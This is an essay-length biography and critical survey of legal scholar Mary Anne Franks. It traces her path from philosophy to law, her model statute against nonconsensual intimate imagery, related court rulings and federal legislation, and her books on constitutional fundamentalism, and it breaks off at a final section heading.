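# Mary Anne Franks: Her Path from Philosophy to Law and Intimate Privacy Advocacy

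## Who is Mary Anne Franks, and how did she come to internet law from philosophy?

Mary Anne Franks is an American legal scholar who works on free speech, civil rights and technology. She is a professor at George Washington University Law School and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a nonprofit that fights online abuse. In 2013 she drafted the first model criminal statute in the United States against sharing intimate images without consent, and she has since written two books on the US Constitution.

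Lawyers call such pictures nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexually explicit or nude images of an identifiable person that someone shares without that person's consent. Most people know it as "revenge porn", a phrase Franks used in 2011 but later considered misleading. The headline of a column she wrote in 2015 described the issue as privacy, not revenge. She and her colleagues use "intimate privacy" to mean a person's control over who sees or learns about their body, sexuality and close relationships.

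Two pieces of American law are the background to nearly everything she has written. The First Amendment bars government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press, among other freedoms. It restrains only government, so a private website can delete a post without violating it, but courts can strike down a law that punishes people for publishing images if the law violates the amendment. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. Courts have read this as a broad immunity from lawsuits. A woman defamed by an anonymous user on a message board can sue the user if she can find him, but she usually cannot sue the board. The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

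### Loyola and Oxford

Franks earned her first degree in May 1999 at Loyola University New Orleans, with a double major in philosophy and English literature. She founded and edited a philosophy journal there, and gives its name as *sous rature* in one version of her curriculum vitae. The phrase means "under erasure" and refers to the philosopher Jacques Derrida's practice of crossing out a word but leaving it legible. That same year, before she had a doctorate or a law degree, she published an article on "cyberspace ideology" in *Janus Head*, a journal of literature and continental philosophy. Franks (2024) still lists the article in a later version of her curriculum vitae.

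Franks went to Wadham College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship. She earned an MPhil in European literature, French and German, in June 2001, and a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in January 2004. Her doctorate was in modern languages and literature rather than philosophy, but her examination fields were continental philosophy (mainly ethics), psychoanalytic theory and gender theory. In December 1999 she spoke at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association about rape in war and genocide, and a year later about women under the Taliban.

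### The thesis

*Enjoying Women* (Franks, 2016), the thesis Franks submitted in 2003 and posted online in 2016, is about a fantasy about women's sexual enjoyment that she finds in philosophy, psychoanalysis and popular culture. She means the title to refer to both women who enjoy and women whom others enjoy.

The argument uses a term from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, *jouissance*, which means an enjoyment so intense that it goes beyond pleasure and can become painful. In the 1970s Lacan suggested that women have access to a jouissance of their own that language cannot express. Franks examines the ethical and political effects of a culture's belief in this "enjoying woman", not what women in fact enjoy. She asks above all how the belief affects the way people see sexual violence and respond to it.

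Slavoj Žižek, a Slovenian philosopher who reads politics through Marx and Lacan together, is both the thinker Franks finds most useful and her main opponent. Žižek treats racism as a matter of enjoyment. The racist resents the way another group supposedly enjoys itself, and takes pleasure in hating it. On this view, racist violence is political and can't be dismissed as a private quirk. Franks wanted to treat sexual violence the same way, but she argues that Žižek's theory doesn't allow it, because he adopts Lacan's idea of the woman whose enjoyment lies outside the social order. Placing women's sexuality outside that order makes it hard to explain violence against women as something the order produces.

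From this she concludes that the Western liberal order is defined both by capitalism and by its habit of depoliticising sexual violence, which roughly means treating rape as a private misfortune for which no institution has to answer. She also claims that the fantasy brings Western liberalism close to the Islamic fundamentalism it takes for its opposite. These are broad claims to base on theory, the novels of Michel Houellebecq and the films of Michael Haneke and David Lynch. Such works can show how a culture imagines women, but they are poor evidence of how a jury weighs a rape complaint.

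### Harvard and Chicago

Franks earned her law degree (JD) at Harvard in 2007. She spent the summer of 2005 with the investigators in the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the summer of 2006 at a New York law firm. In 2007 the National Association of Women Lawyers gave her its award for an outstanding law student. She also taught throughout law school. She first taught ethics, philosophy and world religions at Quincy College in Massachusetts, then worked at Harvard from 2005 to 2008 as a lecturer in social studies and a teaching fellow in government, philosophy and English. Her Harvard courses ranged from existentialism in literature and film to a seminar on the limits of free speech called "Shouting Fire", and the university gave her four teaching awards.

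In 2008 she went to the University of Chicago Law School as a Bigelow Fellow, a post for people starting a career in law teaching. She taught legal writing and a course on the social meaning of crime. Some of her new colleagues were already arguing about online abuse. Brian Leiter, who works on law and philosophy, had drawn attention in 2005 to racist and sexist posts on AutoAdmit, a message board for law students. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the law professor Saul Levmore edited the essay collection *The Offensive Internet*. Franks thanks all three in her first two major articles on the subject, along with Catharine MacKinnon, the legal scholar who did most to persuade courts that sexual harassment at work is sex discrimination. She presented an early version of the first article at a Chicago workshop in April 2009.

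### "Unwilling Avatars"

*Unwilling Avatars* came out in 2011, after Franks had moved to the University of Miami. In it, she set out to explain why so many people made light of online abuse. She blamed what she called cyberspace idealism, the belief that the internet is a realm of the mind where people leave behind their bodies, and the prejudices that go with them, and take part as equals. Its classic text is the Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace, which John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to protest a 1996 US telecommunications law. The avatar, the figure or pseudonym under which a user appears online, matters to idealists because users choose it themselves.

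Franks begins by arguing that idealists are inconsistent: they treat online speech as fully real, so that the law must protect it, but online harassment as not quite real, because nobody physically touches the victim. She uses the term "unwilling avatars" for real women whose names, faces or bodies are used online without their consent. A harasser might create a false profile of a woman, post naked pictures of her, or describe what he would like to do to her. Franks's examples include Kathy Sierra, a programming instructor who suspended her blog and cancelled speaking engagements after death threats and doctored photographs, and the women law students whose bodies AutoAdmit's users ranked. Most of the harassers wrote under pseudonyms but named their targets, sometimes with a home address, so they kept the freedom to choose an identity while forcing one on the women.

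The article's main philosophical argument comes from John Locke. Idealists describe the internet much as Locke described the state of nature, a condition of freedom and equality before there were governments. But Locke distinguished liberty from licence, which is using one's freedom to harm other people in their life, health, freedom or possessions. He thought people need law when they cannot keep to that limit themselves. Franks argues that the internet had long been in a state of licence. Women who closed their blogs, changed jobs or left school because of harassment had already lost liberty, a loss that people overlook when they say regulation can only take freedom away. A law that restrained the harassers would distribute liberty more evenly.

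She similarly uses John Stuart Mill against opponents of regulation, who often cite him to argue that government should leave the marketplace of ideas alone. Mill in some ways feared society's tyranny more than the state's, and Franks classes harassment as the kind of social tyranny he had in mind. She grants that he would not have silenced every ugly opinion.

One can accept Locke's distinction and still ask who decides which posts do harm. Franks acknowledges that many scholars think the law should address only the restraints it imposes itself. She compares a Black man kept out of a restaurant by a "whites only" sign with another who stays away because the customers jeer at him. The wrongs differ, she writes, but both men have lost liberty. That seems right, but it leaves open what a court may do to the customers.

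The last step explains why she calls the abuse discrimination. The offline world already reduces women to their bodies, she argues, and many women went online hoping to get away from that. Online harassment reduces them to their bodies again, an effect she calls double embodiment. Attackers can stay anonymous and find an audience quickly, and their posts are hard to erase. Search engines then show the posts to a woman's employer, classmates and children, so staying off the site does little to protect her. Franks draws on Danielle Citron, a law professor whose 2009 article "Cyber Civil Rights" argued for treating such abuse as a civil rights matter. Franks's own evidence is mostly a series of cases, which show how bad the abuse could get but give much less indication of how common it was. She says that nobody yet knew how often women harassed men, or one another.

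### "Sexual Harassment 2.0"

A year later she had a remedy to propose. Franks (2012), in *Sexual Harassment 2.0*, took it from employment law.

American law has never given people a general right not to be sexually harassed. It protects them in certain places: at work, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; in schools and colleges that take federal money, under Title IX, a 1972 law; and, to a lesser degree, in rented homes and prisons. In those places the law focuses on whoever is in charge rather than on the harasser. An employer who knows, or ought to know, that staff or even customers are harassing a worker must act promptly or face liability. Franks thinks this changed offices, because employers wrote policies and set up complaint procedures to stay out of court.

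This body of law assumes that harassment and its effects occur in the same place. A woman may have a claim if a colleague keeps making obscene remarks to her at the office, but not if an anonymous stranger makes them on a message board, even if her work suffers just as badly. Courts had begun to extend the rule. New Jersey's highest court held that Continental Airlines could be liable for harassment on an electronic bulletin board that its pilots used, since what happens outside the workplace tends to affect conditions inside it. But those harassers were the victim's co-workers, and courts had not extended the rule to strangers.

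Franks would replace the old rule with two questions. Did the harassment do serious and discriminatory harm? If so, does an identifiable person or body have effective control over the place where it happened? For online abuse, she answers yes to both. The website's operator has that control and can see how many users are attacking someone, warn or ban them, and write rules in advance.

Franks gives the example of C, a law student with a summer job at a large firm. C notices that she gets copying and simple research while the other students get the important cases. Then she overhears a lawyer at the firm mention the "racy stuff" about her on AutoAdmit, a site she has never heard of. She looks it up and finds threads about her supposed diseases and promiscuity, and a poster who promises to be waiting in the bushes when she gets back to law school. She starts missing work, quits halfway through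 the summer and loses her chance of a permanent job. Back at school she hears other students discussing the posts, skips classes and thinks about leaving. C has suffered the effects of harassment at work and at school, and Franks would let her hold the site's operators liable.

Because a site may carry an enormous number of posts, Franks would make site operators liable only for harassment they actually knew about. She borrows this standard from the law on schools, and it is easier on defendants than the rule for employers. She also suggests that sites limit their policies to posts that a reasonable person would expect to damage the target's work or education. Congress would have to amend the discrimination statutes or write a new one, and add federal discrimination law to the exceptions in Section 230.

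Franks regards free speech as perhaps the most important objection to her plan. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, had argued that harassment law already pushes employers into banning valuable speech. She replies that her plan doesn't change that dispute, since anyone who accepts harassment law in the office has no new reason to reject it online. This reply is too quick, as she partly admits. Miranda McGowan, another law professor, defends workplace harassment law partly because of what workplaces are like, and would give speech more protection in places meant for public discussion, which is how many website operators see their sites. Franks suggests in answer that a website is something like a restaurant or a hotel, whose owner cannot be wholly indifferent to the people who use it. But this analogy gives the least support to C, the victim who most needs it, because C never used AutoAdmit.

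She also considers putting the burden on Google but decides against it. Copyright law already had a system under which companies take material down when they receive a complaint, and she thought a search engine under a similar rule would probably delete whatever people complained about without checking. A website operator who risks a lawsuit for ignoring a complaint has much the same incentive. Her best defence, made elsewhere in the article, is that a mistake does less harm online, because a wrongly banned user loses an account, while an employee might lose a job.

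Franks had written earlier that criminal law was particularly unworkable against online harassment because it depends on identifying people who hide behind pseudonyms. Yet by February 2013 she had published a blog post whose title called for a federal criminal law against "revenge porn", and that same year she drafted her model statute. The two positions may be easier to reconcile than they seem. In the Rhodes Project's *Profile with Mary Anne Franks*, a 2013 interview, she said that the person who spreads such images is usually a vengeful former partner, and a victim can often name him.

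### From the thesis to the internet

How much the Oxford thesis had to do with all this is partly guesswork. In *Unwilling Avatars* she quotes Otto Weininger, the Viennese philosopher who thought a purely female being would have no soul, and whom she had taken on in the thesis. She also draws on Freud. But she does not cite the thesis, and her own summary of *Enjoying Women* mentions neither the internet nor the law.

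The best-documented link between Franks's philosophy and her work on internet law is her time in Chicago. Any other link has to be inferred from similarities in her arguments. In 2003 she criticized theorists who placed women's enjoyment outside politics, and in 2011 she criticized idealists who placed the internet outside the law. Both times she argued that treating these things as separate hides violence against women and helps it continue. She also calls the internet's state of liberty a "fantasy", the central word of her thesis. The similarity probably reflects a habit of mind, but it doesn't show that one project grew out of the other. She was already interested in cyberspace in 1999, before she wrote the thesis, and her legal argument draws heavily on MacKinnon and Citron.

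### Miami and George Washington

Franks spent thirteen years at the University of Miami School of Law. She joined as an associate professor in 2010, became a full professor in 2015, and was also affiliated with the philosophy department from 2016. She taught criminal law and procedure, family law, the First and Second Amendments, technology policy, and a course on bias and the law. She told the Rhodes Project that the best part of the job was exploring human psychology and hard questions of justice and equality through criminal and family law. In the autumn of 2013, she taught American criminal law as a visiting professor at the University of Navarra in Spain.

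Miami named her a Dean's Distinguished Scholar in 2019, an honour for faculty whose scholarship has influenced the legal profession. In 2021 it gave her the Michael R. Klein Distinguished Scholar Chair for her scholarship and advocacy on civil rights and technology. That year she was also a visiting scholar of the Knight Foundation. She gathered research for it on the internet and democracy and organised a symposium with Eric Goldman, a law professor and one of the best-known defenders of Section 230. From 2020 to 2024 she led a project, funded by the National Science Foundation, on online sexual abuse during the Covid-19 pandemic.

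The weekly *Miami New Times* named Franks one of its people of the year in 2013, the year of the model statute. Women lawyers in Miami-Dade County gave her their "Women Making History" award in 2015, and the *Miami Herald* listed her among Florida's 50 most influential leaders in 2018.

In 2023 she moved to George Washington University to take up the Bernard professorship, a chair that covers civil rights law, technology and intellectual property. Her faculty profile, George Washington University Law School's *Mary Anne Franks*, still listed her in that chair in November 2026. It also lists her as a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts model laws and influential summaries of existing law, and as an affiliate fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a position she has held since 2019.

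## What has she done to make sharing intimate images without consent a crime?

### Holly Jacobs and the start of CCRI

In 2012 Holly Jacobs, a graduate student in Miami, wrote to Franks after reading an article of hers that mentioned revenge porn. Franks told the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) that Jacobs then came to her office with a three-ring binder.

Jacobs and a long-distance boyfriend had exchanged intimate photographs over three years. After they broke up, she received an email giving her 22 minutes to reply before "the distribution" began. Three days later, the pictures were on more than 200 websites and her boss had received them. According to Franks (2021) in *Drafting an Effective “Revenge Porn” Law*, Jacobs then spent a month writing her dissertation by day and sending takedown notices at night, until the pictures were gone. Within two weeks they were on 300 sites, and she changed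 her name.

Police told Jacobs that her former boyfriend owned the photographs and could share them freely. After she contacted a US senator's office, Florida prosecutors charged him with cyberstalking as a misdemeanor, the lesser class of crime. Investigators had traced one post to his internet address, but he denied releasing the pictures and said someone had hacked him. Citron and Franks (2014) report in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* that prosecutors then dropped the case because they thought a misdemeanor could not justify a warrant to search his computer.

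Jacobs asked Franks whether the law allowed this. Franks remembers answering that in most places it did, according to UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, a conversation recorded for the group's tenth anniversary. Jacobs said the law should change and that she wanted Franks to help. Franks hesitated. She had worked on pornography as a graduate student and didn't want to talk about it any more, and she had never lobbied or drafted a law. But Jacobs was prepared to go public under her new name, knowing that people would look up the pictures again, and Franks says this shamed her into agreeing. She put Jacobs in touch with Danielle Citron.

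Some accounts date CCRI to 2012 and others to 2013 because it began in two stages. According to the University of Miami's *Cyber Civil Rights Initiative Joins Miami Law* (2015), Jacobs started a campaign called End Revenge Porn in August 2012 and later folded it into CCRI. Franks's George Washington Law School curriculum vitae lists her as a founding member from 2013, the year from which the group counts its anniversaries. She was vice-president from 2014 to 2018 and has been president since. She has directed its legislative and technology policy since 2014, advising lawmakers and pressing companies to change their rules. CCRI also runs a crisis helpline.

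### The model statute

Franks first published her draft law in 2013 on a law blog, where commenters told her she hated free speech and would destroy the internet. The text in her working paper from that September, *Combating Non-Consensual Pornography* (Franks, 2013), is two sentences long, plus definitions and exceptions.

The first element is disclosure, which covers selling, lending, mailing and exhibiting an image as well as posting it, so leaving a DVD on a car windscreen counts. The image must show another person's naked intimate parts or that person having sex, and the person must not have consented to the disclosure. The last element is a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the draft, people keep this expectation when they share a picture within a confidential relationship. Franks exempted the ordinary work of police and courts, and images of people who had voluntarily exposed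 themselves in public or commercial settings.

Franks deliberately left motive out of the September text, but it also had no requirement about what the accused knew. Under a literal reading, someone could be convicted despite honestly believing that the woman in the picture had agreed. Franks fixed this in later versions, including the one in the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), a short guide with the same title as her article with Citron.

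| | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Disclosing | Knowingly disclosing | Knowingly disclosing or threatening to |
| Person shown | Another person | An identifiable person | Identifiable from the image or the details shown with it |
| Lack of consent | No knowledge required | Knew or should have known | Knew, or recklessly disregarded the risk |
| Expectation of privacy | Required | Required in one of two versions | Optional |
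| Public-interest exception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wish to cause harm | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A post on the blog of a criminal defence firm, Bennett & Bennett (2015), complained that Franks had quietly added the public-interest exception without admitting that her critics had a point. In the anniversary conversation, she said she had used the criticism to refine the text. The changes are substantial, and the critics deserve some of the credit.

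### The case for a crime

Citron and Franks begin by arguing that someone who sends a photograph to a lover has not consented to its publication, any more than a client who gives private information to a financial adviser has. They compare the opposite view to treating a woman's consent to sleep with one man as consent to sleep with his friends.

They also argue that existing law left most victims without help. A lawsuit costs money, draws attention to the pictures and can't remove them from everywhere they have spread, and many people who post them can't pay damages. Copyright claims work against websites, but only the person who took the photograph can bring one. Harassment laws usually require repeated acts, and some require contact with the victim. In 2014 a New York court dismissed an aggravated harassment charge against a man who had posted his ex-girlfriend's nude photographs on Twitter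 and sent them to her employer and her sister, but not to her.

Citron and Franks base their First Amendment argument on the Supreme Court's distinction between matters of public concern and purely private ones. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio commentator who broadcast an illegally recorded call about teachers' pay, but suggested that penalties might be acceptable if a recording contained only domestic gossip. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it protected a church that had picketed near a soldier's funeral, and mentioned videos of an employee's sexual activity as an example of a private matter. Citron and Franks conclude that a narrow criminal statute would survive a First Amendment challenge.

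When Citron made a similar argument in 2013, the defence lawyers at Bennett & Bennett answered that the passage in *Snyder* came from a civil case and was not part of the holding. They added that the Supreme Court had never relied on the distinction when judging a law that made speech a crime. Citron and Franks reply that the Court generally applies the same First Amendment rules to civil and criminal penalties. Their reading is reasonable, but in 2014 it was still a prediction about how the Court would rule.

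Citron and Franks disagreed about what prosecutors should have to prove. Citron wanted proof that the accused knew there was no consent, while Franks would have accepted proof that the accused "should have known". Franks's 2021 text, which requires at least recklessness, is closer to Citron's position. Citron also thought a law might need proof that the victim suffered harm, and Franks did not.

Franks also changed how she described the wrong. In 2013 she considered it sexual abuse more than an invasion of privacy, and suggested that states might make offenders register as sex offenders. In her 2021 guide she calls it an invasion of privacy, a description that fits the Supreme Court cases better.

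### A man who wants the money

Suppose a woman sends her boyfriend a nude photograph of herself. After they break up, he sells it to a website that pays for amateur pictures. Her face is visible, but he leaves out her name. He has no grudge against her and hopes she never finds out.

A man who sells a picture of a woman's intimate parts that she sent him, without her agreement to the sale, is guilty under Franks's draft. He disclosed the picture without her consent, and she kept her expectation of privacy when she sent it to him. He is also guilty under the later versions, because he knows she hasn't consented.

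Florida legislators considered a bill in 2013 that probably would not have led to the man's conviction. It covered people who posted nude pictures "for the purpose of harassing" the person shown, and it defined harassment as conduct intended to cause substantial distress. The man wanted money and hoped the woman would never find out. A prosecutor could ask jurors to infer that he intended distress because it was an obvious result, but his hope that she would never find out is evidence against that. The bill also required identifying information, such as a name, alongside the picture. The law California passed that October would not have covered him either, because it required intent to cause serious emotional distress and applied only to pictures the defendant had taken himself.

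In 2017 CCRI researchers surveyed 3,044 American adults who used social media. One in eight had been threatened with the sharing of an intimate image without their consent or had had one shared. About one in twelve had had an image shared. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be targets, and nearly half of the victims' images had been shared by text message. One in twenty participants admitted sharing an intimate image without consent, and nearly 80 per cent of them gave a motive other than wanting to hurt the victim.

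Only about 150 people, one in twenty of that sample, admitted to sharing a picture, and they had good reason to deny malice. The survey also covered only social media users, so its results can't be generalized to all adults. Franks thinks the true number of victims is higher, since the survey left out minors and some victims don't yet know that their pictures are circulating. Even if many of the answers about motive were self-serving, spite doesn't seem to be the typical reason for sharing.

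### The ACLU's objection

In a passage quoted by the hostile blog Simple Justice (2015), Franks wrote that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) demanded that laws against sharing intimate images without consent cover only people who had been intimate with the victim and who acted with intent to harass or harm. The ACLU dropped its opposition to California's bill once it judged the wording narrow enough.

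The ACLU worried that a broad law might reach people other than its targets. In 2014 it challenged Arizona's new law on behalf of booksellers, publishers and others. The law had no exception for news or art, so a shop could have faced charges over a history book containing a nude photograph. Arizona agreed not to enforce the law and later passed a narrower one. Franks's September 2013 draft also had no exception for news or art.

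Franks answers that a public-interest exception protects the bookseller directly, while an intent requirement exempts people who trade in pictures for profit or amusement. She points to highway patrol officers who passed around photographs from arrested women's phones as a "game". She adds that most criminal laws do not require proof of motive. Courts in New York and North Carolina struck down cyberbullying laws partly because words such as "harass" and "torment" were too vague, so she thinks an intent clause could make a statute easier to challenge. If legislators insist on mentioning harm, she would have them use the test of whether a reasonable person would know that the disclosure would cause it.

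Her exception deals well with the bookseller's case, but it depends heavily on what "public interest" means, and someone deciding whether to publish would want a firmer answer. In 2013, while former congressman Anthony Weiner was running for mayor of New York, a woman released explicit pictures that he had sent her during an online affair. Citron and Franks point out that his text messages or censored copies of the pictures would have proved the affair, and they decline to settle whether the public had any legitimate interest in the pictures themselves. A few pages later, they write that a properly worded exception would protect the woman.

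### What the courts decided

Franks filed amicus briefs in five state cases about laws against sharing intimate images without consent. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The state's highest court upheld the law each time.

Vermont's Supreme Court ruled first, in *State v. VanBuren* (2018). It declined to exclude intimate images shared without consent from First Amendment protection, and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. *Revenge Porn and the First Amendment* recounts that the statute passed this test. But Vermont's law requires intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The ruling therefore didn't test Franks's position, and it weakens her warning that intent clauses can create constitutional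 problems.

The Vermont prosecution failed a year later. The woman had sent the pictures to a man who was not her partner at the time, and the court saw no evidence that she could reasonably expect him to keep them private. Franks's first draft also required a reasonable expectation of privacy. By 2021 she had put that requirement in brackets as optional, noting that the phrase might cause more confusion than it resolved.

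*People v. Austin* (2019) was the better test, because Illinois had based its law on CCRI's model and did not require proof of a bad motive. On an account she shared with her fiancé, the defendant had found nude pictures of a neighbour and the neighbour's messages to him. The wedding was cancelled. When he told his family she was to blame, she sent his cousin a letter giving her side, along with the messages and pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law over two dissents, using a more lenient standard than Vermont's. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2020, which left the ruling in place but did not endorse it.

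Many people would sympathise more with this defendant than with the man who sells a photograph, but Franks's model statute treats them alike. The reasoning about Weiner suggests she would probably answer that the defendant could have made the point with the messages alone.

The highest courts of Minnesota, in *State v. Casillas* (2020), and Indiana, in *State v. Katz* (2022), also upheld laws that required no intent to harm, and did so under strict scrutiny. A Texas appeals court struck down that state's law in 2018 as more restrictive than necessary, but the state's highest criminal court read the statute narrowly and reversed that decision in *Ex parte Jones* (2021). The rulings from Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana are strong evidence against the claim that the Constitution requires proof of malice, though the US Supreme Court could still disagree.

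### Fifty states, but not her law

By Franks's count, only New Jersey, Alaska and Texas had criminal laws that clearly applied before CCRI existed. Ten states had such laws by May 2014. The last state was South Carolina, where the governor signed a criminal law on 12 May 2025 (South Carolina General Assembly, 2025). Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States* now lists laws in all fifty states and Washington, D.C.

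Most legislatures rejected her view that the crime should not require intent to harm. Foley (2021), in *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You*, counted 36 of 50 statutes that required some intent to harm. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found a specific intent requirement in most states, and Magaldi and Sales (2024) found one in most of the 51 jurisdictions they studied. South Carolina's felony applies to people who share images intending to cause physical, mental, economic or reputational harm, and a first offence carries up to five years in prison, according to WRHI's *South Carolina Enacts Law Against Nonconsensual Image Sharing, Including AI Deepfakes* (2025).

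Illinois is the clearest case of a state that followed Franks. By Foley's figures, 14 statutes have no intent requirement, but that doesn't mean all 14 legislatures copied her. New Jersey's law took effect in 2004, and Franks used it as a starting point for her own. CCRI advised drafters in most states, but Franks acknowledges that the final laws don't always reflect its advice.

### Lawsuits and fakes

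Franks also worked on civil remedies. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes laws for states to adopt, made her the reporter for its 2018 act on the unauthorised disclosure of intimate images, according to her American Law Institute biography. A reporter prepares the text for the commission's members to debate. The act lets victims use a pseudonym to sue people who disclose their images or threaten to. This reduces a problem Franks raised in 2013, that a privacy suit generally requires a further breach of privacy. South Carolina adopted the act in May 2026, after a House vote of 108 to 0, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act* (2026).

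Franks's original draft of a criminal law doesn't cover most deepfakes, because it applies to images of a person whose intimate parts are exposed, and the exposed body in a deepfake usually belongs to someone else. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit community whose members built face-swapping software in 2017 and used it to put women into pornography, according to Tech Policy Press. In a 2019 article with fellow law professor Ari Waldman, Franks argued that a concern for free speech should include the women whom such videos silence. She prefers the term "digital forgery" and has drafted model language on it. Illinois passed a law in 2023 that lets people sue over digitally altered sexual images of themselves.

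Intent requirements also cause problems in deepfake laws. A Texas law defines a deepfake as a video made "with the intent to deceive", so a man who labels his video as fake could argue that it falls outside the definition, though the label does little for the woman in it. Franks also thinks deepfakes show the weakness of the old advice never to take nude photographs, since a fake can now be made from an ordinary profile picture.

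### The federal crime and the 48-hour rule

Franks wanted a federal crime because Section 230 limits state prosecutions of websites but not federal ones. In 2013 she began working on a bill with the office of Jackie Speier, a Democratic congresswoman from California. This led to the Intimate Privacy Protection Act of 2016, which Facebook and Twitter backed. *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (Franks, 2016) describes her 2013 statute as the bill's template. The bill was reintroduced twice in altered form, most recently as the SHIELD Act, which the House passed in 2021 as part of a larger bill on violence against women. Congress enacted the larger bill in March 2022, but the final version gave victims a right to sue in federal court and did not make sharing the images a federal crime.

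The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, or threaten to, whether the images are real or made with AI. For real images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it. The man who sold his ex-girlfriend's photograph could therefore be guilty if the sale harmed her, even if he didn't intend it to.

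The Act also requires platforms to take an image down within 48 hours of a victim's complaint and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, according to a summary by the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a system for this.

CCRI supported the criminal penalties but opposed the removal rule. It argued that the rule had too few safeguards against false complaints, so people could use it to remove lawful material. Franks had raised a similar objection in 2012, when she decided against putting such a burden on Google. CCRI also feared that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, might be lenient with companies friendly to the administration. In the criminal section, it objected to an exception for people who publish images of themselves, which might protect a man who appears in the picture with his victim.

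Supporters of the rule reply that prosecution comes too late for someone whose pictures are spreading now. Franks herself supported this point in a 2013 working paper, where she wrote that most victims want the material removed more than they want money. Holly Jacobs got her pictures removed, but they reappeared, and the duty to look for copies addresses that problem. But a platform has only two days to decide whether a complaint is genuine, and the Act penalises it for leaving up an image it should have removed but not for deleting a lawful one in good faith.

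## What do her two books argue, and how have critics answered?

Franks's dispute with the ACLU over intimate images was part of a larger disagreement about how Americans read their Constitution. She argues her side in two books, *The Cult of the Constitution* (2019) and *Fearless Speech* (2024).

### Constitutional fundamentalism

Franks grew up attending a fundamentalist church in Arkansas. In The World's *Americans are prone to reading Constitution as scripture, says legal scholar* (2021), she says Americans often read the Constitution the way she learned to read the Bible. She calls this constitutional fundamentalism, and her first book attacks it.

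Franks argues that fundamentalists both revere the Constitution and read it selectively, treating one or two favourite rights as nearly absolute and ignoring the clauses that might limit them. According to the publisher's page for *The Cult of the Constitution* (Stanford University Press, 2019), she finds this selective reading among both conservatives and liberals and thinks it keeps the Constitution serving white male supremacy.

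She says the Constitution has worked that way since it was written. She adds that people who believe in white male supremacy may tolerate new rights for women and nonwhite men, as long as those rights don't conflict with white men's. This explains how the country could abolish slavery and give women the vote without, in her view, changing whose rights come first. It also makes the thesis hard to test, because a defender can describe almost any advance as compatible with white men's rights.

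Franks also describes "victim-claiming", in which powerful people present themselves as the injured party. USSO's *Book Review*, published by the British Association for American Studies, treats this as a vital link between her accounts of religious and constitutional fundamentalism.

Her most provocative comparison is between the National Rifle Association (NRA) and the ACLU. As the Catholic magazine Commonweal explains in its review, the NRA answers threats to gun rights by calling for more guns, and the ACLU answers threats to free speech by calling for more speech. Franks thinks other people suffer the consequences of both policies. The ACLU's best-known case of this kind came in the late 1970s, when it defended neo-Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. In a chapter on the internet, Franks argues that the two kinds of absolutism converge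 online in a general hostility to regulation.

On guns, Franks had already criticized "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat. Her 2014 article *Real Men Advance, Real Women Retreat* argued that these laws favour aggressive men over women who fight back against violent partners. The main gun case she has addressed since the book is *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), about a federal law that bars people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns. An appeals court had struck the law down under a test the Supreme Court set in 2022, because it found no historical gun law that was similar enough. The test judges laws that protect women against laws from a time when women could not vote. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. Franks and her colleague Joan Meier titled their comment on the ruling *Resisting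 the "Suicide Pact" For Now*. "For Now" is fair, since the Court loosened the historical test but kept it.

### Why equal protection comes first

Franks finds her remedy in the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. She wants people to read every other constitutional right in light of that guarantee. She uses it much like the golden rule, so that people who claim a right for themselves must accept the same right for everyone else and consider the harm their own use of it does to others.

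Courts don't use the clause that way. It restrains government, not private people, so a woman whose stalker says he was exercising free speech has no equal protection claim against him. Even against the government, the Supreme Court has generally required proof since 1976 that officials meant to discriminate. Franks is therefore asking judges to weigh rights against one another far more openly than they do now, and many of her critics don't trust judges with that power.

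In 2020, the book won two PROSE Awards from the Association of American Publishers, one in Legal Studies and the broader Award for Excellence in Social Sciences. It also shared a gold medal for current events at the Independent Publisher Book Awards.

Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, another law professor, organised a symposium on the book at the legal blog Balkinization in late 2019. The blog's founder, Jack Balkin (2019), called his contribution *An Anti-fundamentalist Believer in the Church of the American Constitution*. The title fits, and it raises the question of why anyone who opposes white male supremacy should keep faith with the Constitution if it has protected that supremacy from the start.

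*Constitutional Reckoning* (Franks, 2019), her reply to the symposium, begins with Barbara Jordan, a Black congresswoman from Texas. During the 1974 hearings on impeaching President Nixon, Jordan declared her total faith in the Constitution and said she would not stand by while it was destroyed. Franks describes a Black woman using a document written to enshrine white male supremacy to hold the country's most powerful white man to account. She concludes that an elite can exploit the Constitution and that others can use it to stop the abuse.

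This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Franks should give up on the Constitution. It is weaker evidence that equal protection is the key to the document, because Jordan was relying on the impeachment power. Franks's stated hopes for the book are more modest. Franks (2019) wrote on the website Rorotoko that she wanted to improve Americans' constitutional literacy and encourage a critical rather than reverent attitude.

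### Rewriting the first two amendments

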